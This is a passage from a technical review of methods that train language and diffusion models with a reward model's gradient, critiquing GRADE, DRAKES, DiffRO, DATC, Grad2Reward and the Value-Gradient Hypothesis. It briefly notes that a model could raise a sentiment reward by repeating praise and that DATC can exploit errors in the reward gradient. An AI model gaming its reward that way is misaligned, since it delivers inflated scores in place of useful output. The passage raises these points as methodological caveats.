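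The baselines may also have been weak. All the methods used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for 250 updates of 16 responses each. REINFORCE hardly changed the model, since the KL divergence from the original stayed near zero. Its score of 0.617 may therefore be close to the untuned model's score, which Nel doesn't report. Each REINFORCE update also took half as long as a GRADE-STE update, so REINFORCE could have made twice as many in the same time.

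GRADE-STE's KL divergence was about 10 to 12. The training objective subtracts 0.1 times the KL divergence from the reward, which appears to be a probability, with a maximum of 1. If the plotted divergence is the one in the objective, GRADE-STE's penalty was between 1.0 and 1.2, and its objective would have ended below zero, compared with near 0.6 for REINFORCE. GRADE-STE would then have done worse than REINFORCE on the objective both were supposed to maximize, despite having the highest reward.

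A sentiment classifier can show that the gradient gets through 64 draws and changes the text in the intended direction, but not whether the text is any good, since a model could raise this reward by repeating praise. Nel doesn't measure fluency or report human ratings, and tests with the same classifier used in training. Nel also suggests that GRADE-STE generalizes unusually well because its test score exceeded its best validation score, 0.686. But validation ran every 100 updates and the test came after update 250, so the model had 50 updates to improve after its last validation.

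### Does GRADE reduce the variance?

Nel states as a general result that, under "mild regularity conditions", the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than the REINFORCE gradient, and that their variances are equal only if the model's choices are deterministic. Nel only sketches the proof and doesn't specify these conditions. The sketch relies on the reward being smooth and on an analogy with continuous variables.

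The two-token generator from the previous section is a counterexample, even though its reward is a straight line between the tokens, which is as smooth as a reward can be. When both tokens are equally likely, REINFORCE without a baseline has a variance of 0.0625, compared with 0.35 for Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, Gumbel-softmax has the lower variance, so the result can hold at high temperatures.

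GRADE's measurements are also inconsistent with the proposition. The proposition describes the soft-token version, whose reported figure is more than 1,300 times REINFORCE's. The gradient norm in that version sometimes exceeded 200, which Nel attributes to the mismatch between soft and real tokens.

Nel describes the straight-through version's figure as over 14 times lower than REINFORCE's. Nel lists these figures as variances in the results but calls them standard deviations in the text. If they are standard deviations, the ratio of the variances would be about 200 or more. Neither ratio is very informative without the size of the average gradient. Multiplying any estimator by 0.01 cuts its standard deviation by a factor of 100 but adds no information, and AdamW largely cancels the change anyway. Noise relative to the average gradient is the useful measure, though a biased estimator can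 have very little noise and still point in the wrong direction.

The experiment also didn't test low temperatures. The schedule was supposed to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but training stopped after 250, when the temperature was about 1.8.

### Large vocabularies

A high temperature causes more trouble when the vocabulary is large. Suppose the best token's logit is 16 higher than those of 150,000 others. Ordinary sampling then picks it 98% of the time. Dividing all the logits by a temperature of 8 reduces its lead to 2, and there are so many other tokens that sampling then picks it only 0.005% of the time. If we first discard all but 20 candidates and divide by 4 instead, the best token keeps a probability of about 74%.

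*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports this problem in a language model trained to reason about chess. The model wrote four intermediate tokens using a straight-through Gumbel-softmax. With the whole vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a temperature of 1 gave almost no variation and a temperature of 8 gave incoherent output. Keeping only the top 20 tokens, with a temperature of 4, gave useful variation. The temperature there changes which token the model writes, whereas GRADE-STE's temperature affects only the backward pass. Even so, GRADE-STE's limit of 256 tokens similarly prevents thousands of implausible tokens from dominating the gradient. But a token outside the limit gets no gradient, however highly the reward model would score it.

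### Diffusion language models and longer text

Wang, Uehara and colleagues also tried DRAKES on text, using a masked diffusion model with 130 million parameters. The model generated 20 tokens, and the reward was a classifier's score for non-toxicity. DRAKES raised the average score from 7.0 to 10.0, slightly above the 9.8 that guided sampling achieved without training. The researchers report only this score, so the test has the same weakness as GRADE's.

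Zekri and Boullé used SEPO for a task closer to ordinary training on human feedback. They trained a model with 320 million parameters to write 128-token replies, using a reward model based on human preferences. GPT-3.5 rated the replies of the two tuned versions above the original's in 64% to 76% of comparisons. The published replies are still largely incoherent, which isn't surprising for such a small model that wasn't first fine-tuned on conversations. The whole experiment ran on one GPU with 24 GB of memory.

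Later work on diffusion language models continued in this direction. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses a second discrete choice, namely which positions to fill in next. These models usually fill in the positions with the most confident predictions, but ranking positions by confidence has no useful derivative. The method instead samples positions, favouring those with confident predictions, so that the choice has a log-probability to differentiate. *IDRF* (2026) also uses a policy gradient to train on recorded sampling choices, for DNA, images and text.

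Relaxations are still commonly used to guide a diffusion model during generation, without changing its weights. *VGAS* (2026) calls the straight-through Gumbel-softmax the standard fix here, but lists its high variance as a weakness. Guidance is easier than training because it only has to improve the current output, and a program can discard bad candidates.

Some language models also use soft tokens in their reasoning. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) generates them with Gumbel-softmax but trains the model with a GRPO-style update, without using the gradient of a reward model. The Gumbel noise makes the reasoning random enough to explore and lets the method assign credit to token probabilities.

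### What the successful cases have in common

| Experiment | Vocabulary | Length in tokens | Reward | Evidence beyond the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAKES, DNA | 4 | 200 | Enhancer activity | Accessibility rose from 1.5% to 92.5% |
| DRAKES, proteins | 20 | One protein | Stability | Success rate rose from 34% to 79% |
| DiffRO, speech | 6,561 | 25 per second | Recognition of the text | Word errors in Chinese audio halved |
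| DiffRO, emotion | 6,561 | 25 per second | Emotion classifier | Listeners heard more emotion but no gain in naturalness |
| DRAKES, text | About 50,000 | 20 | Toxicity classifier | None |
| GRADE, text | About 152,000, cut to 256 | Up to 64 | Sentiment classifier | None |

Sequence length doesn't predict which attempts succeeded. The DNA sequences were three times as long as GRADE's reviews, and ten seconds of speech takes 250 tokens. Truncating the gradient helped with DNA, so length causes difficulties, but they were manageable.

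Vocabulary size fits the results better, because a straight-through gradient depends on the reward's slope from one token towards the others. With four letters, the reward model's training data contains every alternative many times in many contexts, but with 152,000 tokens, most alternatives appear rarely or never at a given point in a sentence, so the slopes towards them are less reliable.

The type of reward matters at least as much. With the same model and vocabulary, DiffRO did well on recognizing words and poorly on emotion. A recognizer has to account for every word and has a definite right answer, while an emotion classifier has only a few labels and can reach the right one because of a click in the audio. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers are more like the emotion classifier, as is a reward model that gives a long answer one overall preference score.

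These explanations are hard to separate because the tasks with small vocabularies also had the most easily checked rewards. A better test for language models, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train one model with a relaxation method and another with well-tuned GRPO, using the same preference reward model and responses of several hundred tokens, and have people compare the results.

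## Can a language model use the reward gradient without differentiating through sampling?

GRPO can train a language model without the reward gradient, but it gives every token of a response the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if a response succeeds because of one correct step, training reinforces the filler around that step just as strongly. A reward model's gradient contains information about individual tokens, so several papers from 2026 keep the policy gradient for the update and use the reward gradient only to set each token's weight, which doesn't require differentiating through sampling.

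### Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment

Hu and colleagues published Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment, or DATC, in October 2026. It begins like GRPO, by sampling eight responses to each prompt and computing an advantage $A$ for each. A backward pass through the frozen reward model then gives the reward gradient $f_t$ at every token's embedding.

The next step converts $f_t$ into a gradient for the generator's logits. With $W_b$ for the reward model's embedding of token $b$, the product $f_t^{\top}W_b$ predicts, up to a constant, the score with $b$ at position $t$. Let $C_t(b)$ be this prediction minus its average under the generator's probabilities $p_t$. The straight-through estimator then gives

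$$g_t(b)=\frac{p_t(b)\,C_t(b)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with a lower limit for groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

GRPO moves the logits in a different direction. To make the drawn token $y_t$ more likely, it raises that token's logit and lowers the others, in proportion to

$$k_t(b)=\mathbf{1}[b=y_t]-p_t(b).$$

If $A$ is negative, it moves the opposite way. DATC measures how well the two directions agree with the inner product $d_t=\sum_b g_t(b)\,k_t(b)$. A positive $d_t$ predicts that making the drawn token more likely will raise the score. In a response of $T$ tokens, each token's advantage becomes $A\,w_t$, with

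$$w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{A d_s/\tau}}.$$

The weights are positive and average 1, so the response keeps the sign and mean of its original advantage. DATC standardizes the credits within the response, then raises the temperature $\tau$ until every weight lies between 0.25 and 4.

Suppose a response has three tokens, and at each position the generator chooses among the same three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model's slopes predict rewards of 1, 0 and 2 for these options, and $\sigma$ is 1. If the program draws the third option, then the first, then the second, the weights are:

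| Option drawn | Credit $d_t$ | Weight if $A=1$ | Weight if $A=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.232 | 1.83 | 0.25 |
| First | 0.062 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Second | −0.258 | 0.25 | 2.22 |

DATC mainly reinforces the option with the highest predicted reward when the response is good, and mainly suppresses the option with the lowest when the response is bad. It still suppresses the best option in a bad response, but only a quarter as strongly as GRPO would.

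The reward gradient also affects the direction of training, not just the distribution of credit. When the credits differ only slightly from their average $\bar d$,

$$A\,w_t\approx A+\frac{A^2}{\tau}\,(d_t-\bar d).$$

The second term has the same sign in good and bad responses, so it always favours the tokens that the reward gradient favours. DATC can therefore exploit errors in that gradient, although the limits on the weights restrict how far it can do so in one update.

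### Results in four settings

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, starting from both the lightly fine-tuned base version and the official instruction-tuned version of each. Each run used 2,000 prompts and 250 updates. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Each cell shows GRPO's result, then DATC's.

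| Starting model | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 10.9 → 13.4 | 37.4 → 49.6 | 28.5 → 39.3 | 7.70 → 7.99 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 13.8 → 14.4 | 72.8 → 73.7 | 73.6 → 74.9 | 8.36 → 8.41 |
| Llama, base | 4.6 → 11.8 | 9.7 → 12.6 | 2.8 → 5.1 | 5.61 → 5.78 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 19.6 → 24.7 | 21.6 → 27.1 | 8.4 → 9.4 | 7.13 → 7.45 |

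DATC did best in every comparison, but the gains on the instruction-tuned Qwen model are weak evidence because they are smaller than one standard deviation across DATC's three training runs on all three judged benchmarks. The base Qwen model improved most, and human evaluators agreed with the automatic judge there. Seven evaluators picked the best of four methods' responses to each of 120 prompts, and DATC's response was chosen for 65% of the prompts, compared with 17% for GRPO's. The gains on the base models aren't due to longer answers, since DATC's responses ended up shorter than GRPO's. DATC used only 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time.

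These results show little sign that DATC makes overoptimization worse. On the base Qwen and instruction-tuned Llama models, each additional point of reward from DATC raised the AlpacaEval score more than a point from GRPO did. On the base Llama model, it raised the score slightly less.

Two ablations on the base Qwen model show that the weights have to be on the right tokens. Shuffling the weights within each response reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 32.6%, below that of plain GRPO. Replacing $d_t$ with the product of the two vectors' lengths, which ignores whether they point the same way, reduced the win rate to 1.5%, lower than before reinforcement learning.

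### Credit from a judge's verdict

*Grad2Reward*, from February 2026, applies a similar idea to a language model that acts as a judge. The judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, reads a response together with one criterion and answers "True" or "False". For each criterion that the response meets, the method estimates each token's contribution to the verdict by taking the inner product of the token's embedding with the gradient of the verdict's log-probability. A softmax turns these contributions into shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the reward.

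A token's return is the sum of the rewards from its position to the end of the response. Its advantage depends on how this return compares with the average over all tokens in the group, so tokens in the same response can have advantages of opposite sign. For example, if a four-token response gets a reward of 1, split across its tokens as 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the returns are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. If the only other response also has four tokens and gets a reward of 0, the average return is about 0.29. Training then discourages the last token of the better response because its return is below this average.

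The return also leaves out any reward assigned to earlier tokens. This makes sense in a game where players score points along the way, because later moves can't change points already won, but the reward model scores the response as a whole. If the gradient assigns all the credit to the first token, the last token gets none, even if the last token determined the score.

Despite this, the method beat GRPO with the same kind of judge in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of medical and scientific questions. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 5.4 points and averaged 2.8, as scored by a larger model not used in training. On two medical benchmarks, GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same level.

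Direction matters here too. When the gradient's length replaced the inner product, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored between 38.0 and 38.7 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 44.5 for the full method and 39.5 for GRPO. (The paper's ablation gives GRPO a score of only 32.2, but this row repeats the untrained model's results.)

### Why the credit can be wrong

Both methods use a first-order estimate, which can fail because the reward's slope at one token may be a poor guide to the reward of another token. *Grad2Reward* extrapolates especially far because it compares the response with an input whose embeddings are all zero, and the judge was never trained on such an input.

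*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* estimates how the score would change if a neutral token replaced each real one, and the choice of neutral token can change the results considerably. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 53.8% with a padding token, 51.4% with zeros and 50.3% with the token that ends a response. Rewarding each reasoning step without dividing the credit among its tokens gave 50.6%. Using the sign of the estimate as well as its size lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 52.6%, whereas DATC and *Grad2Reward* both did worse when they ignored direction. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on the base Qwen model, the token-replacement method did no better than GRPO.

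A first-order estimate also keeps the rest of the text fixed. Suppose a response contains "12 + 15 = 27, so the total is 27". The estimate for changing the first 27 to 28 applies to the contradictory sentence "12 + 15 = 28, so the total is 27", although a model that had generated the first 28 would probably have given 28 as the total too.

DATC's credit also becomes very small when the generator is confident. With only two possible tokens, if the drawn one has probability $p$ and a predicted reward advantage of $D$ over the other, in units of $\sigma$, then

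$$d_t=2p(1-p)^2D.$$

This is $0.25D$ at a probability of 50% but only $0.0002D$ at 99%. A confident mistake may therefore get little extra suppression, even if the reward model's slope correctly identifies it.

Finally, DATC treats the logits at different positions as independent, although the same weights produce them all. Hu and colleagues compared DATC's predicted advantage over GRPO with an estimate based on the actual weight changes in 100 batches. Both were positive in every batch, and their correlation was about 0.6. But the second estimate used the same straight-through gradient, so the test doesn't show whether the true expected reward improved.

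Researchers disagree about whether influential tokens should count for more. *GRAIL* (2026) uses the language model's own gradients, not a reward model's, to give larger weights to tokens linked to logical errors, and reports better mathematical reasoning in five models. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measures how sensitive the outcome is to each token and gives smaller weights to the tokens with more effect.

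### The Value-Gradient Hypothesis

GRPO works on long responses even though it has no value network to identify the important tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues try to explain this with their Value-Gradient Hypothesis (May 2026), which is that GRPO's ordinary backward pass already carries similar information.

The argument begins with a continuous relaxation of text generation, in which each state $s_t$ leads to the next through a differentiable function. Backpropagation through time works from the last position to the first and computes how future reward changes with each state:

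$$\lambda_t = D r_t + (D f_t)^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}.$$

Here $Dr_t$ is the slope of the immediate reward and $Df_t$ is the Jacobian of the next state with respect to the current one. On average, $\lambda_t$ equals the gradient of the value function, the expected future reward from a state. If each action is a mean plus noise of a fixed shape, and the reward is differentiable, the score-function and pathwise updates are equal on average. The proof uses integration by parts, as does the derivation that connects Flow-GRPO with backpropagation for images.

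With real tokens held fixed, GRPO's backward pass has a similar form:

$$\hat\lambda_t = A\,\frac{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\partial h_t}+J_t^{\top}\hat\lambda_{t+1},$$

where $h_t$ is the final-layer hidden state and $J_t$ is the part of the Jacobian that passes through attention. The part through the drawn token, which Asadulaev and colleagues consider small for most tokens, is missing.

However, the similar form doesn't make the two signals equal. The first equation passes back slopes of the reward, while the second passes back slopes of log-probabilities multiplied by a single number. The proof that they agree on average assumes additive noise, and sampling a token from a vocabulary doesn't meet that assumption. So the hypothesis doesn't show that GRPO recovers a reward model's gradient.

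The second equation also has a problem as written. The paper describes a transformer in which attention at the next position uses states from below the final layer. With the tokens fixed, one final-layer state can't affect the next, so $J_t$ would be zero. The argument would have to use the lower-layer states instead. A policy gradient can assign credit without attention anyway, as the earlier two-token example showed.

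The experiments don't test credit assignment over long responses either. Asadulaev and colleagues trained 20 checkpoints of a language model with 1 billion parameters to copy a label (A, B, C or D). The reward was the probability of the correct answer token. They predicted each checkpoint's improvement from the strength of its gradient signal and how much its reward could still rise. The rank correlation between predicted and actual improvement was about 0.60. They describe the set-up as partly toy-like.

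### Soft tokens with an ordinary reward

A model can also avoid discrete choices during its reasoning by passing soft tokens, which are mixtures of tokens, from one step to the next. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that models mostly follow the most likely token in each mixture, so their reasoning resembles always choosing the top token, but that adding Gumbel noise improves the results. *SofT-GRPO* uses this noise to make soft reasoning trainable. It stores each token's noisy log-probability and computes how likely the stored values are under the current weights, which gives the probability ratio that GRPO needs. As *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) explains, the stored values stay fixed during the update and only the model's probabilities depend on the weights. The reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, enters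 the update only through the advantage. Asadulaev and colleagues nevertheless cite the method as an example of replacing reinforcement learning with backpropagation through time. Across three models, SofT-GRPO raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by only 0.13 points over ordinary GRPO, but it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 2.19 points. Training collapsed when the Gumbel-softmax temperature was 0.25 instead of 0.1. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) later used the same probability ratio to train models that answer questions about images.
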